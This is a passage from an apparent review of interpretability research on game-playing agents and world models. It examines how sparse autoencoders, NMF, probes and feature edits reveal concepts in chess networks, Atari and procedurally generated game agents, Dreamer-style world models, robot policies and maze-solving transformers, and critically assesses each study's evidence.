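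In a harder middlegame position, BT4 gives its highest probability, 42.7%, to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. Lin and colleagues say that even their annotator, who is rated above 2100, might miss it. The pathway contains features for opening a file for a rook and for a later queen attack on f7, but no explicit feature for how the knights work together on c3. This suggests that even a detailed pathway can leave out part of what makes a move good.

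### Networks that imitate people

Monroe and colleagues fitted a dictionary to Maia-3, a transformer trained to predict human moves. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which the features of one layer help to reconstruct that layer's output and the outputs of later layers. The transcoder covers two of the network's eight layers and has 8,192 features. They report that many of these features correspond to forks (one piece attacking two others) or pins (a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one) and activate most strongly on the squares involved. Other features made sense only when the active squares were visible as well as the positions.

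Monroe and colleagues show the first 20 features from each of two layers. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample and presents the dictionary more fairly than the hand-picked examples in Poupart's study. However, they chose the two layers partly because these seemed the most interpretable, and they don't score the features or test them with rules.

They also report a sparsity of 0.90. If that means 90% of entries are zero, about 800 features are active on each square, compared with 30 for BT4. A single readable feature would then describe only a small part of what the layer computes.

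Maia-2, an earlier network, also takes the players' ratings as input, so researchers can give it one position and ask for a weak or a strong player's move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the network represents less about the board when it imitates a weak player. The researchers trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as forks and undefended pieces, at 11 rating levels. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating. The network still represents these concepts at low ratings, so something must change in how it uses them.

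Jiao and colleagues used an SAE to test this. They averaged the output of a feed-forward layer in Maia-2 over the model's eight tokens, none of which stands for a particular square. Each position therefore gives one vector of 1,024 numbers, and a feature can't be traced to a square as it can in BT4 or Maia-3. The dictionary has 16,384 entries. Its activation rule, JumpReLU, sets a feature to zero unless it passes a threshold learned for that feature, and the loss penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength.

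Jiao and colleagues used labels twice, both times after fitting the dictionaries. First, they compared dictionaries of different widths and kept the one whose individual features best matched 93 labelled concepts, a benchmark taken from work on language models trained on chess transcripts. These were 64 piece locations and 29 properties such as checks and open files. Then, for each of the 172 concepts used with the probes, they ranked all features by how well their strength separated positions with the concept from positions without it. Only features that matched a listed concept could enter the experiment, so it tests whether a dictionary is useful for controlling known concepts but provides little evidence about its ability to discover new ones.

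For the steering test, the researchers collected positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating level but plays the best move at some higher level. For each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they multiplied the strengths of up to 20 top-ranked features by a factor between 2 and 20, rebuilt the layer's output from the changed features and ran the rest of the network to get a move. They chose the number of features and the factor using training positions, then tested them on other positions. The table shows how often Maia-2 played the best move after this change.

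| Rating given to Maia-2 | No change | Random features | Selected features | Retrained policy layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Steering the selected features tripled the share of best moves at the lowest ratings and helped less at higher ratings, where there was less to correct. At the levels where Maia-2 had previously gone wrong, the share of moves that ignored the concept, such as leaving a threatened piece in place, fell from 93.7% to 48.6%. Blunders fell from 52.5% to 32.1%. Probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, which is consistent with steering mainly changing how the network used information it already had.

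The last column shows the results when Jiao and colleagues froze the rest of the network and, separately for each concept, retrained only the final linear layer, which turns activations into move scores. This recovered far more of the best moves than multiplying the dictionary's sparse features did, so either the features captured only part of the useful information or multiplying them was a crude way to use it.

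The random features are a weaker control than they seem, because most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given position, and multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero. Steering with random features may therefore have changed the activations much less than steering with the selected ones. A stricter control would use unrelated features that are active as often and as strongly as the selected ones.

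## What have they found in agents that play Atari and generated levels?

The chess networks receive the type and position of every piece as input. An agent that plays a video game usually receives only pixels, so it has to learn to recognise a wall or an enemy before it can respond to one. Most of the agents researchers have examined this way are small convolutional networks that learned by reinforcement learning. Some play Atari games, which start the same way every time. Others play games in which a program generates a new level for each attempt, and this difference may affect how readable the agents' features are.

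### Objects in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the far right of the level. In 2020, researchers trained a small network on generated CoinRun levels for about two billion steps, then used NMF to find out which objects it recognised. The network sees one image at a time and has no memory. Since the coin is the only reward, the network's value output is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

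The researchers first applied NMF to the activations of the third of five convolutional layers. As in the AlphaZero study, each location supplied one vector, here of 32 numbers. They named the resulting directions by looking at the image patches that activated each one most strongly. Some names were simple, such as "coin", while others were vaguer, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

NMF worked better on attributions, which measure how much each activation contributes to an output. For the value output, the researchers calculated

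attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα.

Here a is the layer's activation and F(a) is the value the rest of the network computes from it. The gradient ∇F is the rate at which the value changes with each entry of a. The integral averages this rate as the activation grows from zero to its actual size, and ⊙ multiplies this average by a, entry by entry. The attributions across all channels and locations add up to F(a) − F(0).

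Suppose the value rises by 0.04 for each unit of a coin channel and falls by 0.03 for each unit of a buzzsaw channel. With strengths of 2 and 1, the attributions are +0.08 and −0.03, and the value is 0.05 higher than it would be with both channels at zero. NMF works only on non-negative numbers, so the researchers separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows of the matrix.

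Attributions usefully leave out anything the network detects but doesn't use. With only four factors, the method separated buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixed group of agents or enemies moving right. Fitting these factors required no object labels, although the value output guided the method towards objects that mattered for the reward.

Each factor consisted almost entirely of one channel. NMF had mostly picked out channels that already responded to particular objects, rather than separating overlapping directions. Even so, a channel could respond to more than one thing. The coin feature also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the image, where the game displays the agent's speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so the network can use location to distinguish them from the square.

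The features also helped explain some of the network's errors. In one frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching agent looked like a buzzsaw.

### Removing an object from the network

The researchers tested two of the names by editing the network. For a feature with direction v, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received

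a − v(v · a)/‖v‖²

instead of a. This removes whatever part of the activation lies along v. They then had each edited agent play 10,000 levels and recorded what it collided with when it failed.

| Network | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
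| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

This is good evidence that both features are named correctly, because the agent kept playing after the edit and the extra failures mostly involved the expected object. Removing the enemy feature also increased collisions with enemies moving right, but enemies can turn around, so some of those enemies may have been moving left when the agent should have reacted.

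The buzzsaw feature carries only part of the network's information about buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed at them in 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature increased failures by only about 39% as much as making buzzsaws invisible did. Repeated edits raised this to about 50%, but going further harmed the agent's other abilities. The researchers conclude that the network has other ways to detect buzzsaws.

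They did not run this test on the coin feature. In ordinary levels, the coin is always at the far right, next to the wall that ends the level. Another group later put the coin in random places, and agents trained on ordinary levels mostly ran past it to the end. The network from the 2020 study did the same, even though it had a feature that responded to coins and raised the value estimate.

That second group also repeated the NMF analysis on the changed levels. Several features now showed coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none picked out coins alone. In one episode they plotted, the value rose much more when the agent approached the end wall than when it saw the coin. They used the changed levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions, so their result doesn't show whether the original coin direction responded less or only contributed less to the value.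 As with the key and the door in the worked example, you can't tell from ordinary levels which of two things matters if they always occur together.

### Varied levels and readable features

The CoinRun researchers found readable features mainly in the third layer, which detects objects. Features in earlier and later layers were much harder to read. The layout of objects changes from level to level, but the game draws those objects from a small set of images and follows a few simple rules.

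This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis: a network tends to develop interpretable features at some level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. A network can memorise data that hardly vary, but more varied data make it more likely to learn features that also work in new situations.

To test the idea, they trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's eight main features were interpretable, without seeing how many levels the agent had trained on. The table shows the results for each set, averaged over both agents and both researchers.

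| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so a good training score is a poor guide to how readable a network will be. The overall trend is strong, but the ratings are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess the number of levels from how smoothly the value changed, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers describe the results as illustrative and the hypothesis as highly unproven.

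### Ms. Pac-Man

Ms. Pac-Man has much less variety than CoinRun because it starts the same way each time and only the player's moves introduce randomness. In the study of 24 deep Q networks, DuPlessie added variety by making the previous action repeat at random. These networks only choose moves, whereas the world models that others have trained on Atari games predict the next screen.

When 50 of the 2,048 features are active at a time and three quarters of the 2,048 are dead, the live features are active on 9.8% of frames on average, just below DuPlessie's rough limit of 10% for an interpretable feature. The average is 8.1% when 70% are dead and 16.3% when 85% are dead.

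The features behind these averages differ greatly in how often they are active. DuPlessie reports that many of the live features have moderate densities, which means that others must be active very often. Suppose 400 of 512 live features are each active on 2% of frames. Together they account for only 8 of the 50 features active in an average frame. The other 112 must account for the remaining 42, so they are active on 37.5% of frames on average. In a dictionary like this, most features could be readable even if most of those active in a typical frame were not.

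DuPlessie judged several features by hand, looking at the frames that activated them and their effect on the agent's choice of action. Most features with a suitable density made sense, but a large minority did not.

Feature 748 is one of the clearest. It is active on 7.97% of frames, most strongly when the player is leaving the bottom right corner after taking a power-up. It discourages moving down or right and encourages several moves up or left, which makes sense because the player has already collected many of the points on the right. However, this description is based on the frames where the feature is strongest. DuPlessie doesn't report what share of the other activations fit it, and 8% of all frames seems like a lot for leaving one corner.

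DuPlessie had earlier fitted a dictionary of the same size to a single Ms. Pac-Man network in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*. About 80% of its entries appeared dead over 1,000 games. Feature 55 is active on 1.05% of frames, when the player is moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it makes turning back less likely.

Feature 1410 is active on 2.39% of frames. It fires when the player is losing the last life, wherever this happens. The game ignores the joystick at that point, so the feature can't affect play. DuPlessie concludes that the network learned the concept even though it brought no benefit in training. But the concept may have helped, because a deep Q network has to estimate future reward on every frame, even when its actions no longer matter, and recognising that the game is over would make this estimate more accurate.

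The earlier paper also explains how to calculate a feature's effect on the action values. The dictionary describes the last hidden layer, and a single linear layer computes the nine values from it. If a feature has direction d and strength f, and W is the linear layer's weight matrix, removing the feature changes the values by −fWd. Wd is the same in every frame, and only f varies.

This makes feature 63, which combines two situations, harder to explain. DuPlessie reports that it encourages moving up and right in one situation, but encourages moving right and weakly discourages moving up in the other. If the later dictionaries describe the same layer, as they seem to, one feature shouldn't have two different patterns of effects. Removing it may also have changed which other features were active. Both situations call for moving right, so a layer this close to the output might represent them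 along the same direction. The merged feature would then reflect how the network represents the two situations, not a shortage of dictionary entries.

Three of the four features DuPlessie describes in detail involve particular parts of the maze, whereas the CoinRun features correspond to objects that can appear in many places. The diversity hypothesis would predict something like this for a game with a fixed layout. But the two studies also used different layers, and DuPlessie's dictionaries describe a whole frame at once. These differences alone may explain the contrast.

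### Does the number of live features predict the score?

The 24 networks' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. DuPlessie found that the best players tended to have a moderate number of live features, while networks with very few or very many tended to do worse. A quadratic curve explained 33.2% of the variation in scores, or 26.8% after adjusting for the curve's flexibility. If live features and scores were unrelated, a fit at least this good would arise about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.0146).

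DuPlessie suggests that the dictionaries may be capturing the "true" number of features the game requires, and that more would be useless. The evidence for this is weak. The curve leaves two thirds of the variation unexplained, and there were no other networks to test it on. The p-value is also valid only if DuPlessie chose the curve's shape before looking at the data. DuPlessie writes that one would expect better networks to have more live features, which suggests that he chose a humped curve afterwards.

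The study's method of counting features also has problems. DuPlessie used 2,500 games for each network, and better players probably survive longer, which would give their dictionaries more frames in which a rare feature could appear. That could explain why some weak players had few live features, but not why others had many. The method also had no step to revive dead features, and adding one could change all the counts.

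Research on other Atari agents gives another reason to be careful about counting active units. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. Of the 64 neurons in the next layer, these agents used 1 to 11 for Pong, 19 to 26 for Breakout and about 42 for Space Invaders. Removing the active neurons reduced the agents to random play.

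More complex games seem to need more neurons, which fits DuPlessie's idea that a game requires a certain number of features. But when Norton trained the convolutional layers too, Pong agents used 55 to 64 neurons, so the count also depends on how the network learned. A higher count also doesn't always mean a richer representation. In one comparison, agents with frozen layers used 17 to 25 neurons, and their activity was spread over about 10 to 14 effective dimensions. Agents with trained layers used 51 neurons, but their activity was spread over only about 3.6 dimensions.

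### Keys that share channels in Heist

Counting features doesn't help if the network represents a concept by how strongly a feature is active. The Heist thesis from the University of Cape Town may be an example. Its agent used the CoinRun study's slimmed-down convolutional design and trained on unlimited generated mazes. The agent's reward averaged 9.99, so it had mastered the game.

In earlier work on a simpler maze game, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found eleven separate channels that track the goal's location in a network that searches for cheese. Clustering, another label-free method, worked less well on a similar maze agent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) grouped locations by their activations. In the first layer, they could relate each group to the mouse, the cheese, paths or corners, and the groups for corners were very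 consistent. But activations at the mouse's locations were so scattered that one clustering method put each of those locations in its own group. About halfway through the network, the same method put many of the locations into one group and each of the others in its own group.

Heist has four possible targets: three keys and a gem. The researchers recorded the agent walking through a T-shaped maze, and at each step they also ran the network on copies of the image with a different target at the end of the path. The same channels were active for every target, but at different levels. As the agent moved, these levels rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next.

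They then tried to change the agent's target by adding the same number to every activation in the last convolutional layer. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the unmodified agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 sent it to the green key in 94%, while subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%.

The researchers found a possible reason in maps of the activations. Strongly negative values marked parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and these values moved towards zero as it collected each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a positive number may therefore make the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is already gone. The researchers say they are unsure why subtracting a number favours the red key.

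Next, they fitted SAEs to the last two convolutional layers, with four times as many features as channels. The reconstructions preserved the agent's score, but the SAEs still did not learn separate features for the keys. The researchers conclude that the network represents its targets with shared channels, and that this is not polysemanticity, in which one channel responds to several unrelated things and a dictionary should separate them.

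That conclusion needs evidence that the dictionary was sparse enough to separate the keys. The summary of the thesis gives the variance explained and the score, but not the average number of active features or the weight of the sparsity penalty. A dictionary with 128 features can copy a layer with 32 channels exactly by using only 64 of its features, one for the positive values of each channel and one for the negative values. No more than 32 features are then active at a location. If the penalty was weak, training could have ended near this solution, which would also explain nearly 100% of the variance.

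The researchers fitted five SAEs to each layer to check that the result was robust. This makes it less likely that the result came from one unlucky fit, but five weakly sparse dictionaries could all copy the channels. A better test would compare the dictionary's directions with the channels, then increase the sparsity penalty to see whether features for single keys appear.

They might not appear even then. If the network represents the target by the strength of one shared direction, a single feature of varying strength describes the activations well, and splitting it would not lower the sparsity penalty. Both a true representation of this kind and a simple copy of the channels would produce the published result.

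The keys are also easier to tell apart with other methods. A linear probe on one of the two layers identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy. The probe could combine all the locations in the layer, while the SAE described one location at a time, so the SAE may not have been able to represent this information in a single feature. In the first convolutional layer, individual channels identified objects with over 90% accuracy, with five detecting the blue key, five the red key and three the gem. The researchers did not fit a dictionary to that layer.

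The evidence that single SAE features attract the agent to several objects comes from setting one feature at one location to different values, but most of the successful changes used values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. These results show how the network responds to extreme values, and a feature could still be specific to one key at normal strengths.

A simpler experiment on the original channels avoids that objection. When the researchers set activations in three arms of the cross-shaped maze to zero, which is within the normal range, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. Zeroing only 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep it out of an arm, whichever object was there. This is much better evidence that these activations mark where to go, but the experiment didn't use the dictionary.

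A dictionary also added little in Sokoban. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that SAE features for the agent's moves had F1 scores averaging 5.9 percentage points lower than those of single channels.

### Hidden rules

Tan and colleagues had more success matching features to concepts in their sorting-game study, partly because they designed the task around a few known concepts. Each board contains nine objects, and the agent has to sort each object into one of four buckets. A hidden rule determines which bucket is correct for each shape.

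| Shape | Correct bucket under rule 1 | Correct bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent never sees which rule applies, but the two rules differ for every shape, so it can find out with one move. An ideal player gets the first move wrong half the time and makes no mistakes after that. The agent is a six-layer transformer trained first to imitate a program's correct moves and then with reinforcement learning. It usually tries rule 2 first and switches if the game rejects the move.

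The dictionary's loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ) + α‖G(f) − ℓ‖².

The first two terms are the usual ones for reconstruction and sparsity. In the third, ℓ contains the scores the agent gives to its possible actions, and G is a linear layer that predicts these scores from the features. Tan and colleagues set α to 0.1. The third term doesn't require concept labels, but it favours features that help predict the agent's next action.

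For each of eight concepts (four shapes and four buckets), the researchers grouped all the features that had a precision of at least 80%. Recall is the share of decisions involving the concept on which at least one feature in the group is active. Group precision is the share of decisions with an active feature from the group that involve the concept. The researchers calculated the results on 10,000 decisions that they had not used to fit the dictionary.

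| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| Shape chosen | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Bucket chosen | 100% | 51.3% |
| All eight | 89.2% | 61.7% |

The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive than it looks, because the group of selected features is right only about half the time when it is active. Each feature is right at least 80% of the time, but their correct activations overlap while their mistakes add up. For example, if four features are each active on ten decisions, and all four are right on the same eight but wrong on two different ones each, the group is active on 16 decisions and right on only eight.

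A group that was always active would also have perfect recall. If the agent used the four buckets equally often, that group's precision would be 25%, roughly half that of the real groups. The extra term in the loss probably helped the groups match buckets, since the choice of bucket is part of the action. Tan and colleagues don't compare the result with a dictionary trained without this term, so it's unclear how much of the match would have appeared anyway.

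Very rare features could also inflate the recall. The selection rule sets no minimum number of activations, and a feature that is active on only one decision automatically has 100% precision for that decision's shape and bucket. The dictionary has more than 8,700 entries, so even a small share of such features could matter, especially if the researchers selected and scored the features on the same decisions.

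Some individual features seem to represent more than shapes and buckets. One is active at the start of an episode when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. These moves succeed about half the time, as expected if the agent is testing rule 2. Another, feature 8720, is active when the agent correctly puts a square in bucket 2 under rule 1.

Feature 8720 may represent that the agent has worked out the rule, or it may represent only "square to bucket 2". An agent that tries rule 2 first would put a square in bucket 2 only after rejecting that rule, so nearly all such moves would be correct and either kind of feature would look the same. Tan and colleagues analysed saved activations and did not change any features during play. To separate the two readings, one could activate the feature before the first move and see whether the agent also starts to sort the other shapes by rule 1.

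## What have they found in world models?

A world model predicts what happens next, so researchers can do tests like the one suggested for feature 8720 without running the game. They have barely done this so far. Only a handful of studies fit a sparse dictionary to a world model. The best causal evidence comes from transformers that solve written-out mazes, though those transformers were not trained by reinforcement learning.

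### Three kinds of latent state

A world model compresses its observations into a latent state, the numbers it uses to predict the future. The form of this state determines what a dictionary has to describe.

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement-learning agents that learn a world model and then practise inside it. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes the state of DreamerV3 as two vectors joined together:

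hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, oₜ)

Here a is the agent's action and o is the observation. The recurrent part h carries memory from step to step. The network then samples z from a distribution that depends on h and the new image. In recent versions, z is a set of categorical variables, each taking one of several values. *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) calls z, written out as zeros and ones, a very sparse binary vector. For example, 32 variables with 32 possible values each give 1,024 numbers, exactly 32 of which are ones.

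Part of Dreamer's state is already sparse without a dictionary, but that doesn't make it readable. The number of ones is the same for an empty scene and a crowded one, and the training loss doesn't tie any value to a concept. The binary part is also awkward to edit, because adding a small amount of a direction to a vector of zeros and ones gives an input the network has never received. The recurrent part is an ordinary dense vector and suits an SAE better.

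IRIS, a world model for Atari games, turns each 64-by-64-pixel image into a 4-by-4 grid of tokens, each chosen from a codebook of 512, and uses a ten-layer transformer to predict the tokens that follow (Zhang, 2026, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*). An SAE with 512 entries, one active at a time, could reconstruct every codebook vector perfectly by memorising them all, which would reveal nothing new. The transformer's activations are a better target because they combine information from several locations and moments.

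Joint-embedding models represent observations as continuous vectors, called embeddings, and learn to predict the embedding of a hidden or future part of the input. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) stresses that they do this without generating any observations. Their embeddings are much like the activations SAEs are usually applied to, so fitting a dictionary to them is straightforward, but finding out what its features mean is hard.

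The table follows Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), who compare these designs in *One Lens, Many Worlds*.

| World model | Latent state | Decoder | Other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | recurrent vector and categorical variables | yes | reward, end of episode, action, value |
| IRIS | tokens from a codebook | yes | reward, end of episode |
| TD-MPC2 | continuous embedding | no | reward, action, value |
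| I-JEPA | continuous embedding | no | none |

A decoder turns a latent state back into an image, so a researcher can remove a feature, decode the state again and see how the image changes. A joint-embedding model doesn't need a decoder because its loss compares embeddings with embeddings, which lets it ignore unpredictable detail in the pixels. To interpret its features, researchers have to look at the inputs that activate them, or train a probe or a decoder afterwards. A probe or decoder trained this way could pick up information that the world model itself doesn't use.

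### Editing an imagined future

When a Dreamer model receives a new image from the game, it computes z partly from that image. It can also run without images by sampling z from its own prediction, p(z | hₜ), at each step, which produces an imagined rollout. In *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced Dreamer, the agent learns its behaviour from imagined rollouts that start from states the model computed from real past observations.

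This suggests a way to test whether a feature's name is accurate. A researcher runs the model on real images up to some moment, copies the latent state, and edits the feature in the copy. The model then rolls both states forward with the same actions and random numbers. If the feature represents lava ahead, removing it should lead the model to predict that the agent can walk on safely.

With a plain policy, the same edit only shows how the next action changes. If the game continues, the next image will show the lava again and may undo the edit. In an imagined rollout no new image arrives, so the edit can carry through to later predictions. But if the policy chooses the actions during the rollout, the two futures may differ because the agent acted differently rather than because the model predicts a different world. Using the same actions in both rollouts avoids this.

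An edit can also change a prediction without having the intended meaning. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore requires an edit to start the intended trajectory, not just change an immediate readout. Its result must also differ from those of no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at another target.

*RolloutFaith* (2026) tested eleven ways of editing DreamerV3's state in Crafter, a survival game on a grid of tiles. They included shifts along a probe's direction, differences between average states and small trained networks, but no sparse dictionary. Eight steps into the rollout, the 95% interval for every method's gain included zero and stayed within one percentage point of it. The intervals don't cover variation between separately trained world models, but they are narrow enough to suggest that these edits had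 almost no lasting effect of the intended kind. A dictionary feature might do better, but having a name that fits its recorded activations is little reason to expect that it will.

### Dictionaries for Dreamer and I-JEPA

The most direct attempt to find concepts in Dreamer is *Distilling Symbols from Perceptual World Models*, a short undated preprint by Saldyt and Zand. They reimplemented DreamerV3 and trained it on Crafter, with the world model learning only from images. They took a list of the tile types in each scene, such as grass, wood and rock, from the game and calculated how strongly each latent variable correlated with each tile type.

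In the ordinary model, information about each material was spread over many variables. With a sparsity penalty, materials lined up with single variables instead. This is the result one would hope for from a sparse dictionary, but the only evidence is example correlation matrices, and the preprint gives no dictionary size, number of active features or reconstruction error.

Saldyt and Zand added the penalty to Dreamer's own training loss, whereas an ordinary SAE is trained on a frozen network. The agent's reward was slightly lower with the penalty, so the penalty probably changed what the world model learned. If so, the matrices come from two different world models, and we can't use the sparse one to learn which features the ordinary one had. They suggest that the penalty may have been too strong. They did not edit any variable to see whether the predicted future changed, although Dreamer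 has everything this test needs.

Challagundla and colleagues released WorldModelLens, software for such tests that gives different world models a common interface for recording activations, running imagined rollouts and replaying a rollout with an edit. It includes ReLU, top-k and gated SAEs (gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly), along with the usual fidelity measures.

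The demonstration, however, doesn't include an SAE result. It uses I-JEPA, which learns from still images by predicting the embeddings of hidden patches. Challagundla and colleagues compared the patches that receive the most attention with those that contribute most to the prediction. The two rankings were barely correlated, and in three of the four layers the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. This is a useful warning against reading attention as an explanation, but it doesn't test dictionaries. I-JEPA also doesn't model actions, so the demonstration couldn't show how an edit changes the predicted consequences of an action. Challagundla and colleagues list a full-scale Dreamer study as work in progress.

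### Robot policies that predict the future

*Beyond Task Success* has much more dictionary data. It compares three VLAs with four world-action models, robot policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change. Like VLAs, these models usually learn from recorded demonstrations. Cosmos Policy predicts future observations and actions together, while LingBot-VA predicts the future first and then its actions. FastWAM and VLA-JEPA use future prediction only during training.

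The researchers fitted separate top-k SAEs to each policy's activations for the current image, the predicted future and the action. The dictionaries had between 1,024 and 12,288 entries. The data came from runs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and RoboTwin, a harder set for two arms.

They sorted the live features into three types. A memorised feature is active in only a few episodes or layouts, a reactive feature responds to the current stage of the task, and a predictive feature gives evidence about a later state or action. For each policy, they labelled about 45 features by hand, then trained a classifier to label the rest from seven measurements. One measurement, future consistency, is the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and the latent states that follow when the feature is active. Others measure how long the feature stays active and how many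 episodes it appears in.

| Policy | Kind | Predictive, current image | Predictive, future |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | imagines, then acts | 17.0% | 53.2% |
| VLA-JEPA | predicts only in training | 13.2% | 16.9% |
| FastWAM | predicts only in training | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | predicts and acts together | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 1.2% | – |
| π0 | VLA | 0.8% | – |
| X-VLA | VLA | 0.3% | – |

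The table gives shares of live features on LIBERO. The column for the current image is the fairer comparison, because the VLAs have no activations that represent an imagined future. In that column, the world-action models still have a larger share of predictive features, though Cosmos Policy and FastWAM are not far above the VLAs.

The "predictive" labels are weak, partly because the classifier learned the category from only 18 hand-labeled features, half of them from VLA-JEPA. It matched the hand labels in 90.5% of cases in cross-validation, but it relies on how long a feature stays active almost as much as on future consistency. LingBot-VA's features stay active for a long time on LIBERO, but their average future consistency is slightly negative and the lowest of the seven policies. Many of them may therefore have been labeled "predictive" only because they stay active for so long.

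LingBot-VA also ran on only one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, which makes it easier for a feature to appear in most episodes. On RoboTwin, where all three models faced the same tasks, its predictive share for the future fell to 27.1%. Its share for the current image was 18.2%, compared with 2.5% for FastWAM and none for π0.5. The ranking was the same in this fairer comparison, but the 53% figure probably exaggerates the difference.

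The researchers also checked whether the predictive features helped forecast how an episode would go. They trained simple models on summaries of the feature activity, with and without the predictive features. Including the predictive features from the future activations raised the score for forecasting success by 0.060, while including those from the current image lowered it by 0.028. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results for other outcomes were similarly mixed.

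They did not ablate or steer any feature, and they call their evidence associative. LingBot-VA would be a natural model for testing causation, since its actions depend on the future it predicts. One could remove a predictive feature, see how the predicted scene changes, and check whether the robot's movements change accordingly.

### Maps in maze-solving transformers

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* includes causal tests, but its "world model" is the map of a maze that a network forms while solving it, not a model that predicts how an environment responds to actions. The networks learned from a dataset of solved mazes to take a maze as text and output the path.

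The text lists the maze's connections (pairs of neighbouring squares with no wall between them) in random order, with a semicolon after each, followed by the start, the target and the correct path. The mazes contain no loops, so each has only one solution. The researchers studied two six-layer transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which represent each token with 512 numbers. Stan has a learned vector for each position in the text and solved 96.6% of mazes. Terry represents positions by rotating its attention vectors and solved 94.3%.

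The researchers fitted an SAE with 2,048 entries to the activations after each network's first layer. On average, about 28 features were active per token for Stan and 21 for Terry. To find the features for connections, they first compared mazes with and without a given connection. This often failed because changing one connection can change the solution, which also changes the features related to the path.

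Decision trees worked better. A decision tree predicts a label through a series of yes-or-no questions, here about whether a feature's strength is above a threshold. For each connection, the researchers trained a tree on 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without, to tell from the features at the semicolon whether the text had just listed that connection. The features in the tree's questions are the ones that identify the connection.

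In Terry, one feature was nearly always enough to identify a connection. In Stan, it took two features, one specific to the connection and a general one, feature 1422, that appeared in the decision trees for every connection. A second SAE fitted to Stan showed the same pattern. The researchers think this explains why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed, because moving along a probe's single direction would also disturb the general feature.

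As in the Maia-2 study, the dictionary was learned without labels, but the search for features used them. A 7 by 7 maze has 84 possible connections, so one feature for each would take up only 4% of the dictionary. Most of the other features were more spread out and harder to interpret.

A separate analysis of the attention layer supports the names. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's attend from a semicolon to the squares of the connection before it. The researchers calculated the output of Stan's three heads at the semicolon and compared it with the directions of the SAE features. The two matched well after the researchers subtracted 0.6 times the general feature from each specific one, although they chose 0.6 because it gave the best match. They also replaced each head's output with its average from mazes without the connection, and the features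 for that connection changed when they did this to the heads expected to build them.

Then they edited the map. To add a connection, they raised its feature to the highest strength seen in a small sample, and to remove one, they set its feature to zero. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection that isn't in the text has no semicolon of its own. Each test used 200 examples, and an edit succeeded if the network wrote the correct path for the changed maze. In one case, turning on Terry's feature 250 added a connection between two neighbouring squares, and Terry's path went through it.

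This is much stronger evidence than a match between features and labels, because the network has to combine the false connection with the rest of the map to write the new path. In Stan, adding a connection succeeded in only 35% of cases. Setting the feature to a fixed strength of 10 usually worked less well than setting it to its observed maximum, so the size of the edit matters as well as its direction.

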